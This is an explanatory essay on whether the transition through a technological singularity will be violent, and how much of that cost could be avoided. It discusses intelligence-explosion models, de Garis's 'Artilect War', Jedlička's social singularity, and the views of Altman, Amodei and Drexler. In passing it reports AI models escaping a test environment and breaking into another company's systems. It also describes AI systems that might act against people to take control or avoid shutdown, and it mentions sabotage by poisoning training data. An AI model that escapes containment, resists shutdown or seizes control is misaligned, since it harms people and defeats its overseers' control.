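# Will the Transition Through the Singularity Be Violent and Costly, and Could the Cost Be Avoided?

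## What is being predicted, and what "avoidable" means

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast and too strange to forecast by ordinary means. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about when it will come, how long the transition will last, and how much people will suffer. Some predict wars, revolts or a struggle between humans and machines. Others expect daily life to change gradually and mostly for the better. Still others hold that the transition will be harmful by default, but that people could choose a less harmful one. This last view depends on two separate questions, how much harm is likely and how much of it people could avoid.

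### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

The mathematician John von Neumann said in the 1950s that technology was approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant faster ordinary progress. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gave the term its present meaning. For Vinge, the decisive event is when technology creates entities more intelligent than humans. This leads to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that did this much faster still would outpace humans roughly as humans have outpaced animals. Vinge named several routes to such a mind, including computer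 networks, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement, though most later discussion concerns AI. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one stage on the AI route, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, a later stage, is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Vinge noted that "more capable" could mean thinking as a person does but a million times faster, or thinking in ways no person could at any speed. He suggested that a dog's mind, even run very fast, might never reach a human insight.

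A feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s would carry AI from one stage to the other. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a modern version of the loop, AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers, such as writing training algorithms, preparing data, and finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Their improvements would make the next systems more capable, or efficient enough that the same chips could run many more of them. Those systems would then do the next round of research, without anyone having to build a new factory in between.

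Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) point out that most inventions speed up research only once. The first successful office photocopier helped engineers design the next one, but it did not lead to accelerating progress in photocopiers. AI progress could also level off. If the first generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of its successor, the next improves it by a factor of only 1.5, and the gain keeps halving after that, the entire sequence multiplies performance less than fivefold. For sustained acceleration, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times in a row. Studies of past software progress generally find returns above that threshold, and on that basis MacAskill and Moorhouse report roughly even odds that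 the loop would accelerate.

### A century in a decade

Their larger claim does not depend on the loop. They calculate that, on the trends of early 2025, more efficient models and a growing stock of chips together multiply the research AI systems can do by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Such growth is easy to miss until late, because AI systems doing a thousandth as much research as humans would catch up in a little over two years.

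To turn research effort into progress they borrow a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$ is its current level, $S$ is total research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which they put at 0.75, allows for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers achieve only about thirty times as much. The exponent $\beta$, at 2.4, allows for people finding the easy ideas first. With research effort growing at 4 percent a year, technology in this model grows at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent. Progress at ten times that rate for ten years, a century's worth in a decade, would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where the feedback loop never starts and training runs can't grow any larger,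 research effort increases ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

That margin allows for a good deal of error, but it assumes that thought can replace experiment. More minds do not make drug trials or particle accelerators run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and simulate much of the rest, and that rapid progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. They also consider a variant, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel as their numbers grow. The same ten-million-fold increase then yields only a little more than a tenfold speed-up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case is no longer clear. Their estimate is best read as a serious possibility that depends heavily on this one assumption.

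To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War, from outbreak to atom bomb, takes about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real decision, later wrote that the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only twenty-four hours.

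Events would happen faster, but people would still think, argue and learn at their old speed, and many institutions keep fixed calendars. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to give 15 days' public notice of an advisory committee meeting, and during the COVID-19 pandemic its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second picture, in which technology advances as it did after 1925 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They claim that faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes, not that it is worse overall.

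The same total change can thus do very different amounts of harm depending on how fast it happens. If a technology eliminates an occupation over forty years, most of its members can work until they retire while fewer young people enter the trade. If it does so over four years, nearly all of them lose their occupation in mid-career, and a parliament may get one chance to respond instead of ten. Forecasts of the Singularity differ widely on speed. Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the breakthrough. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses the word for any abrupt jump in the economy's growth rate, and counts farming and industry as earlier cases. Those jumps made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Another of similar size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between three weeks and three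 months. Hanson's own figure is a week to a month, which is shorter than his factors imply.

### The state of the question in late 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A year earlier he had published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, replied that today's models cannot change themselves while they run, that every improvement still passes through training or engineering that people initiate, and that intelligence is not a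 single scale on which a machine could overtake a human. The latest independent measurement of the pace of progress comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot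 check the result properly. If METR is right, AI can speed up AI research appreciably while people still start every training run, which weakens Riemer and Peter's objection. But progress at one company that is about twice as fast, with human researchers still in control, falls far short of the runaway Vinge described.

### Four kinds of transition cost

The transition cost is all the death, injury, and loss of income, health and rights that people suffer during the change. Its four kinds have different causes and need different remedies.

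War between states is the most familiar kind. A government might attack a rival to stop it from reaching superintelligence first, or use weapons that AI helped invent, such as the drone swarms and new biological agents that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention. Violence within countries includes riots, revolution, repression and coups, including a seizure of power by a small group that controls the most capable AI systems and no longer needs many soldiers or officials to obey it. Conflict between humans and AI systems would involve the systems themselves acting against people, to take control or to avoid being shut down. Good had this danger in mind when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make "provided that the machine is docile enough".

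Losses without violence are easier to overlook, and they could reach more people than any war. Hanson describes an economy in which machines can do every job more cheaply than humans. Wages fall so low that most people cannot live on them, while owners of land and machine-making businesses grow rich about as fast as the economy grows. Whether people without property starve or live comfortably depends on whether a small part of the new wealth reaches them. People can also lose political power without violence if governments come to depend on taxes from machines and stop needing the consent of workers. One kind of loss can also lead to another, since mass unemployment may cause a revolt, and a revolt may tempt a foreign power to intervene.

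The cost of the transition is a separate question from whether the final state will be good. A terrible decade could lead to a long and prosperous peace, and a transition without bloodshed could end with a few people permanently ruling everyone else. Extinction is relevant to both questions, because the deaths are a transition cost and the absence of later human generations is part of the final state. The distinction matters because people who expect a wonderful future tend to dismiss the suffering on the way to it, and people who fear the future can overlook how peacefully it might arrive.

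### Avoidable cost

Suppose the world's current path will cost 100, in whatever unit one uses to add up deaths and lesser losses, and the people involved could take another path that costs 30. The avoidable cost is the difference, 70, and the remaining 30 is unavoidable if the transition happens. If several other paths are available, the avoidable cost is calculated using the one with the lowest cost.

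The size of a cost doesn't determine how much of it is avoidable. If a transition costs 100 and the best alternative costs 95, it is a catastrophe that people can do little about. If it costs 10 and the alternative costs nothing, the harm is mild but entirely avoidable. Any harm the alternative causes must be counted too. Slower development would give institutions time to adapt, but if it postponed a cure for a disease, the deaths during the delay would be part of its cost. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, these numbers are averages over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A path with a one-in-ten chance of a disaster costing 1,000, and no other cost, also comes to 100.

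Most of the dispute is about what "could" means. It is physically possible for two governments to develop superintelligence slowly together, and both might prefer to. But if each suspects that the other would press ahead in secret, and neither can check, each may race anyway. Economists call this a coordination failure, because everyone ends up worse off than they could have been by acting together. War poses a similar puzzle, since it destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. A government acting alone in this situation can avoid none of the 70, but two governments with a reliable means of inspection could avoid all of it, so much depends on whether they could build one.

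A reasonable standard for "feasible" is what agreements and institutions people could build in time, given roughly the interests and suspicions they actually have. A standard that counted only what people end up doing would make avoidable cost zero by definition, while one that counted anything perfectly honest and unselfish people might do would be too broad to be useful, since it would make nearly every war in history avoidable. Vinge thought the transition couldn't be stopped even if every government lived "in deadly fear" of the outcome, because each advance brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. But he also held that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, and so to make events less hostile to themselves than they would otherwise be.

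Feasibility also changes with time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after AGI, can work only if work on them begins before the intelligence explosion, while no party yet knows that it will win. A government has much less reason to sign such an agreement once it has won than when it might still lose.

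## The prediction of a bloody transition

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, expects a world war late in this century over whether to build superintelligent machines. He expects it to kill billions of people, and he says he has searched for a realistic way to avoid it and found none. De Garis wants the machines to exist, and he expects people who share his view to be one of the two sides in the war.

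### Artilects and the three camps

De Garis calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". In a magazine article, *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he asked which species would dominate the planet and called for a world conference on the subject. He made the full argument later, in a book manuscript, *The Artilect War* (2001), and in a short paper with the same title (2008).

In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimates that an artilect would have trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a person, based on how many bits per second each could process. He takes the brain to have about $10^{11}$ neurons, each connected to about $10^4$ others, with each connection carrying at most 10 bits per second, for a total of $10^{16}$ bits per second. He assumes electronic components will keep shrinking until, around 2020, a device can store one bit on a single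 atom. A hand-held object contains about $10^{24}$ atoms, and if each could switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object would process roughly $10^{40}$ bits per second.

No such device existed in 2020, and bits per second are a poor measure of intelligence. De Garis partly grants this, since he says neuroscience must first discover how to organise that capacity. But his argument for war requires only machines that could exterminate humanity if they chose to, and enough people who believe they might, so it does not depend on the number.

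De Garis expects people to divide into three camps over such machines. The Cosmists want to build artilects, and regard this as something like a religious duty and the next step in evolution. To explain this feeling, de Garis imagines an alien visiting Earth three billion years ago and altering every bacterium so that it could never evolve into anything larger, which would have meant no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Cosmists think that refusing to build artilects would cause the same kind of loss, and they would accept some risk of human extinction to prevent it.

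The Terrans want artilects never to be built. They fear that machines so superior to humans would come to see people as pests, as people see mosquitoes. An artilect might instead remember that humans made it and treat them well, but nobody could be certain of that in advance, and the Terrans do not want to risk humanity's survival on it.

The third camp, the Cyborgs, would become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them believe this would end the dispute, because everyone could make the change. De Garis calls this naive, since it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He also calculates that a piece of advanced computing matter the size of a grain of sugar would have trillions of times the capacity of a brain, so the human part of a Cyborg's mind would be a tiny remnant. Terrans would see a Cyborg as an artilect in human disguise. Because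 they couldn't easily tell Cyborgs from ordinary people, the spread of Cyborgs would frighten them more and bring the war closer.

### The argument for war

De Garis argues that the stakes are higher than in earlier wars because this dispute concerns the survival of the species, not just of countries. Terrans would therefore think it justified to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. Cosmists would see Terrans as killing gods before they are born.

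His next premise is that neither side can give way. Humanity either builds artilects or it does not, and since any artilect carries some risk, no compromise would satisfy someone who insists on no risk. But the premise holds only for such people, because a Terran who can tolerate a small risk has something to negotiate about. De Garis himself describes several compromises. One is a ceiling on machine intelligence, high enough for robots to be useful but too low for them to be dangerous. He also wants research to continue for another thirty or forty years, with a decision when machines begin to approach human ability. In an earlier version of his forecast, summarised in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), the Cosmists would escape into space and leave the Earth to the Terrans, though the separation might not last, since machines that left could return.

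The argument also requires people to see the danger coming. De Garis expects household robots to improve with each model until their owners notice the gap with humans closing and start to ask whether it should. He told the journalist Bruno Bayley that people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart and will fight each other first, which is why he rejects the familiar story of a war between humans and machines.

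This premise restricts the forecast to a slow approach. Political parties and armies take years to form. If an intelligence explosion took AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, Terrans would have little time to organise, unless a prediction had led them to do so earlier. But a slow approach also gives the two sides more time to reach a settlement.

In de Garis's scenario, parties then form around the three positions and the debate grows angrier. Extremists assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans realise that once artilects or powerful Cyborgs exist, it will be too late to defeat them, so they plan to strike first. They overthrow a world government, which de Garis thinks will probably exist by mid-century, and begin a purge. But the Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments, expect the attack, and have armed themselves.

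An attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war. The logic is sound, but whether it justifies an attack depends on how many deaths the Terrans expect. Suppose that eight billion people are alive and a Terran wants only to save as many of them as possible. A purge that killed eight million would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas a war that killed four billion would have to lower it by more than fifty percentage points. Terrans who also counted future generations would accept smaller reductions, but the war would still have to lower the risk far more than the purge. A first strike is therefore attractive mainly to Terrans who expect a quick victory, while de Garis predicts a war in which the other side is ready for them. He acknowledges the irony that humanity would nearly destroy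 itself to avoid the risk of being destroyed. For his war to begin, the Terrans must either badly misjudge their enemy or be almost certain that artilects would kill everyone.

### From three past wars to billions of deaths

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths, which he calls "gigadeath", by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late 21st century. The graph rises from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second.

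De Garis does not give an equation, but it is easy to check what his numbers imply. If deaths in major wars multiply by the same factor in every equal period, then the 130 years from the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 to the end of the Second World War in 1945 give this estimate for a war in 2085, a further 140 years on:

$$D_{2085} = D_{1945}\left(\frac{D_{1945}}{D_{1815}}\right)^{140/130}$$

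With 50 million deaths in the Second World War, the extrapolation gives about 3.4 billion. With 100 million, it gives about 14 billion, more people than are alive today. The extrapolation does produce billions, but small changes in the assumptions change the result greatly. If the Napoleonic Wars killed 5 million people instead of 1 million, the same formula gives between 0.6 and 2.5 billion. If deaths rise by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant factor, a war in 2085 kills between 100 and 200 million, and three data points are too few to determine which curve is right.

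The graph also depends on which wars it includes. It leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of the 1850s and 1860s to which historians commonly attribute 20 million deaths or more. That is about as many as died in the First World War, which was fought half a century later with much more advanced weapons. Disease and famine caused a large share of the Taiping deaths, so a war's death toll depends on more than how deadly its weapons are.

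De Garis's claim that a major war with late 21st-century weapons could kill billions is better supported, though nuclear arsenals are better evidence for it than the graph. But the claim applies to any major war, whatever its cause, and concerns only how bad the war would be. The graph doesn't show how likely such a war is. Weapons have become far more destructive since 1945, yet no war since then has come close to the Second World War in deaths, perhaps partly because people fear those weapons.

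### The disagreement with Goertzel

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts most of this picture but expects a peaceful outcome. The 2025 Mindplex essay *Cosmists and Terrans in space* quotes his definition of Cosmists, among whom he counts himself, as people who care more about the flourishing of intelligence throughout the universe than about humanity as a particular species. He also agrees that Cyborgs are no solution, and likens joining a human brain with an advanced artificial one to joining a cockroach's brain with a human's.

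De Garis has told an interviewer that he and Goertzel share essentially the same vision but differ over politics. They disagree about whether people who fear artilects will organise to kill those who build them. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel hopes that Cosmism will help "nurse us through the transition" to a new phase of being. He sees the philosophy as a way of adjusting to change, whereas de Garis expects it to become the creed of one side in a war.

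De Garis and Goertzel were still debating in 2026 whether an Artilect War was inevitable. The running order in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026) lists a part in which Goertzel discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate toward people. The answer matters a great deal for what happens after such a machine exists, but much less for de Garis's war, which starts beforehand because Terrans would act on their fears. Even if artilects would be kind, someone would have to convince the Terrans of that before there was an artilect to observe.

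Other Cosmists have replied differently. The Mindplex essay predicts a big conflict and offers only the hope that it will stop short of a war that kills billions. It denies that the survival of the human race is at stake, because humanity's AI descendants would carry it on. No Terran could accept this, since Terrans fear being replaced by such descendants. The essay's more useful suggestion is that most artilects might move to the stars and leave the solar system to unmodified humans. The writer Giulio Prisco argued that education and civilisation are making people gentler, and felt confident that Cosmists would not start a war (quoted and criticised in Abbott, 2012, *Transhumanism's Dark Side*). But de Garis expects the Terrans to start it, so Prisco's reply works only if the trend towards gentleness extends to people who believe that their children are about to die.

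### The "social singularity"

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, predicts conflict without assuming artilects or godlike powers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises forecasts of gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly replace people in the economy, culture and government until humans no longer control their own institutions. In these forecasts, people lose their jobs and influence, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because groups harmed by disruptive technologies have often resisted, from the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811 onwards.

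Jedlička's central idea is that people respond to what they believe about a situation, and that their response can change it. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believe that the Singularity is near may strike, pass laws, race to develop AI or turn to violence years before any machine reaches that point. He calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become powerful enough to redirect the development of AI. It could come before the technological Singularity and even prevent it, which would make the prediction of the Singularity self-defeating.

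Jedlička draws his two sides from different groups than de Garis does. "AI-loyalists" would be people whose livelihoods depend on AI, including the owners and employees of AI companies and of the firms that serve them. "Anti-AI radicals" would come from those who had lost work, status or independence. Both groups might also grow for personal reasons, as some people became attached to AI companions and defended them, while others felt that machines were managing their lives and rebelled. Jedlička expects the outcome to vary by region. He suggests that the European Union's social protections might soften the shock, and that the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy and public debate might contain it.

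This difference in origins affects how much of the violence could be avoided. De Garis's camps disagree about whether a kind of being should exist, and it is hard to compromise on that. Jedlička's camps disagree largely about income, work and power, and he says hostile blocs may emerge if governments don't respond with redistribution, protected roles or similar measures. If he is right, ordinary politics could prevent much of the violence.

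Public discussion often presents AI as the route to either abundance or extinction, and Jedlička also argues that this framing can mobilise people, increase their anxiety and justify extreme measures. It could therefore make the second kind of conflict more like the first. A worker who has lost a job to AI may settle for compensation, but one who believes that the companies responsible are about to kill everyone probably won't. An owner who believes that AI will end disease may regard every delay as a crime.

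The evidence for these claims is thin, and Jedlička acknowledges much of the weakness. He calls his historical analogies heuristic, meaning that they suggest possibilities without showing that AI will follow the same course. Most of his cases involve resistance or fighting, so they cannot show how often a new technology leads to serious violence. His present-day examples are hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 screenwriters' strike in the United States, but he concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch. This supports the claim that people can become attached to machines, but it is conjecture that such attachment would lead adults to join a political bloc, or that talk of salvation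 and doom hardens the camps. Jedlička offers no probabilities and says that his framework is not a complete predictive model. He makes a strong case against forecasts that leave out resistance, but it is little help in judging whether that resistance would be bloody.

### Whether the camps would form, and whether they could fight

De Garis's evidence that humanity will split in two comes from his own lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. He had expected about a tenth to say yes, but the votes split near 50/50, sometimes 60/40 one way or the other. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public, and the question allowed only two answers.

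An even vote could also mean either that half the people are devoted Cosmists and half are devoted Terrans, or that nearly everyone is torn and leans slightly one way when pressed. Only the first population is likely to produce armies, but de Garis's own account fits the second. He reports that most of his listeners were highly ambivalent, describes himself as privately Cosmist and publicly Terran, and expects billions of people to feel similarly divided.

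Surveys of the general public could help distinguish the two cases. Jedlička cites polling by the Pew Research Center and YouGov as a sign of public conflict over AI, but he gives no figures and describes the polls as being about matters such as jobs, trust and governance. People can disagree on those subjects without forming two irreconcilable camps. The same person may use AI at work, distrust the companies that make it, want strict regulation and hope for new medicines. For opinion to divide as de Garis predicts, views on these separate questions would have to correlate with one another, and probably with existing loyalties such as party, religion or nation. If worry about AI cuts across parties instead, neither party has much reason to become the Terran one. And if most voters in a democracy are Terrans, they would not need a coup, because they could elect a government that restricts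 AI.

Two hostile camps would need weapons to fight a war that killed billions, but de Garis's own premises leave the Terrans with few. He expects artificial brains to become the world's largest industry, and the defence ministries of China and the United States to be committed to building them. That would give the Cosmists most of the money and nearly all the arms. Terrans without a state could carry out assassinations and sabotage, which might cause terrible harm but would not kill billions. Engineered diseases are a possible exception, because a small group might be able to release one. But a disease would infect Terrans as well as Cosmists, so it would be a strange choice for people whose purpose is to preserve the human species.

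Deaths on the scale de Garis predicts would most likely require each side to control the arsenal of a major power. That could happen if governments divided over artilects, with one banning them while another built them. The war would then be between states, and whether it broke out would depend heavily on their existing rivalries and suspicions.

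## The case that the transition can be gentle

Sam Altman of OpenAI expects the transition to be gentle on roughly its present course. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects it to be dangerous, but thinks companies and governments can remove much of the danger if they act in time. Both men sell the technology they are judging. Both sound hopeful, but their claims need different evidence. Proof that wise policy could make the transition safe would support Amodei's view that much of the harm is avoidable, but it would not show that the present course will do little harm, as Altman expects.

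### Gentle by default

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay from June 2025, Altman writes that the takeoff has already begun and that life so far is much less strange than one might have expected. He thinks robots may be doing useful work in the physical world by 2027, and that nobody can yet imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. He predicts that living through all this will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

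Altman's main reason for expecting a gentle transition is that people get used to things. They are amazed when AI writes a good paragraph, and soon they are asking when it will write a good novel. He says progress is one smooth curve, though it looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they never could before. Over a few decades, he expects small reforms to add up to a new social contract.

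Altman cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for jobs, because people afterward found new things to do and want, though he leaves out what happened to wages and health in the meantime. He adds that humans are hard-wired to care about other humans and not much about machines. A subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and Altman hopes the jobs of the distant future will look even more fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them.

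The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to nearly every step in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He argues that the calm of 2025 proves little because the world becomes strange only once someone builds a superintelligence. A smooth curve is no comfort either, because a quantity that doubles every year follows a smooth curve yet grows by more in its tenth year than in the previous nine combined. Mowshowitz also doubts that people have adapted even to current AI, and thinks they have mostly found ways to ignore it.

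Mowshowitz says that some changes are like decapitation, which nobody adapts to, and that a worker can't adapt to a competitor that is better at everything. Industrial machines were tools that widened what people could do, whereas a superintelligence would do both the old jobs and the new ones. In chess, his example, a human and a computer playing together could briefly beat a computer alone, but then the human no longer added anything.

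Altman's best answer is that people prefer some things to be done by other people. Humans still play chess against each other, and Mowshowitz himself makes an exception for anything that "doesn't count unless a human does it". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives this some theoretical support, arguing that as AI pushes the cost of routine production towards zero, the relative price of human connection, proven authenticity and status will rise. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them. So a market for human work would probably survive. It is much less certain that most people could live on it, because the customers would need incomes of their own, and the richest of them would be the owners of machines and land.

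Altman's plan for the serious risks has two steps. Developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Mowshowitz complains that "solve the alignment problem" is a goal without a method, and he sees a contradiction between giving users a lot of freedom and building systems that serve collective wishes. Altman's plan would answer the second complaint by giving users freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides on. But he doesn't say who would set the bounds, or how, and asks only that the conversation start soon.

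Altman is equally vague about the new social contract. Mowshowitz offers two defences of this. The first, which he considers strong, is that the world isn't rich enough yet, and anyone who names painful trade-offs before they are forced will attract attacks and gain nothing. The second is that a richer society, if it is still in control, can settle the matter later with superintelligent help. But by then the people who own the machines may not need to bargain. Mowshowitz expects that they would treat everyone else rather well, but nothing would force them to. Altman has, however, previously proposed a tax on property and capital to pay for a generous basic income, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute recounts. A government could pass such a tax while it still depends on its workers.

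Altman's forecast of a gentle transition therefore depends on someone solving alignment, nobody monopolising the result and governments sharing out the gains. He gives little reason to expect any of these to happen by default.

A better argument that the transition will be gentle by default is that it will be slow. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who works outside the industry, makes it in Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expects AI to transform the world as much as electricity did, but he thinks the effects, good and bad, will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between a more capable model and a changed economy. If so, institutions and workers will have time to adjust. Altman can't use this argument, because he expects wonders within ten years. It also applies to some costs better than others. A hospital has to reorganise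 itself before AI changes how it treats patients, but a state needs only a few specialists to attack another country's computers with AI.

### A hard passage that people could manage

Quartz quotes Amodei as saying that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027. Each is more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and together they take ten mental steps for every one ordinary humans take.

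He then asks what a national security adviser ought to worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If it obeyed orders, terrorists could hire its citizens as mercenaries, or a dictator or company could use it to dominate the world. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. Its inventions could also change life so quickly that they destabilised societies in unforeseen ways.

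For each danger, Amodei wants limited, deliberate action. He thinks companies should improve the science of training AI systems to have predictable and decent characters. Governments, he says, should start with laws that make developers disclose what they find, and add narrow rules as evidence of particular dangers emerges. He wants democracies to restrict exports of advanced chips, which would give them more time, and to put legal limits on surveillance by AI. He also thinks people who grow rich from AI should be willing to give away their wealth and power, and praises Rockefeller and Carnegie for feeling such an obligation. He wants regulation to be light because it can backfire and it coerces people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. But he also sees "a decent chance" that much stronger action will become necessary, and in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow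 down together.

His account conflicts with Altman's second step. If anyone can use a superintelligence cheaply, so can terrorists. Amodei is skeptical of the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people do. Developers use similar training methods and may build most systems from a handful of base models, so the same flaw could appear in nearly all of them at once. Where attacking is easier than defending, a few hostile systems could do great damage even if the rest were well behaved.

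Amodei's timetable makes his own remedies harder to carry out. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its present rate. Rules that wait for evidence usually take longer than that. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that while governments were legislating, the country of geniuses would immediately start work on better AI, better robots and more efficient computing, and would soon be far more powerful than the country Amodei describes. He also accuses Anthropic of using the case for "surgical" regulation against proposals that were already surgical, such as SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

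This quarrel stems from a disagreement about which courses of action are possible. Amodei holds, as Vinge did, that nobody can stop AI development. If he is right, narrow remedies are close to the best available, and much of the cost is unavoidable. But by September he seemed to think a joint slowdown was feasible, and if it is, more of the cost is avoidable than his essay implies.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expects a hard transition. He told *The Guardian* in 2025 that AI would be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. Taken literally, this means a hundred times as much change per year, which makes Altman's precedent much less reassuring. According to *탈희소성 사회가 된다면* ("If we become a post-scarcity society"), an opinion article in South Korea's Kyunghyang Shinmun, Hassabis and Amodei both accept that sharing the gains fairly is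 a political question that technology can't settle. The article lists tools governments could use, including taxes on capital instead of labour, strong antitrust law, pay for care work, and a national fund that holds AI wealth and pays every citizen a dividend. The main obstacle is that each tool requires concessions from people who now hold capital and power.

### Abundance as a reason not to fight

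Such people might concede more readily if the gains were large enough. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) and presented an earlier version in a 2018 talk. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopian" outcomes are futures in which nearly everyone would be much better off than today, so rivals all have reason to aim for them.

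Suppose two rivals each own half of the world's resources, and the total is about to grow by a factor of $G$. Suppose also that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Going from \$100,000 to \$200,000 is then worth as much as going from \$100 million to \$200 million. Compared with its present position, a rival gains $\ln G$ from keeping half of the enlarged total and $\ln 2G$ from taking all of it, so half is worth this fraction of the whole:

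$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln 2G}$$

| Growth of the total | Gain from half | Gain from the whole | Half as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 1.10 | 37% |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 5.30 | 87% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.60 | 91% |

Now suppose the rivals could fight, with the winner taking all the growth and the loser keeping only what it owns today. If the total grows a hundredfold, fighting makes sense only for a side with more than an 87 percent chance of winning, even if the war destroys nothing. A side that valued every dollar equally would fight at any chance above 50 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They note that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume people are somewhat more averse to risk than a logarithm implies. On that assumption, half of the enlarged total is worth about 96 percent as much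 as all of it.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the loser. On a logarithmic scale, going from half the total to all of it is always worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however much the total has grown, so growth makes losing worse without making winning more valuable. If the loser shared in the growth, this effect would disappear. Suppose the winner took 90 percent of the enlarged total and the loser got 10 percent. Fighting would then be worthwhile if the chance of winning were above 73 percent, whether the total grew a thousandfold or not at all. So on this measure, abundance discourages a fight only when the fight puts that abundance at risk.

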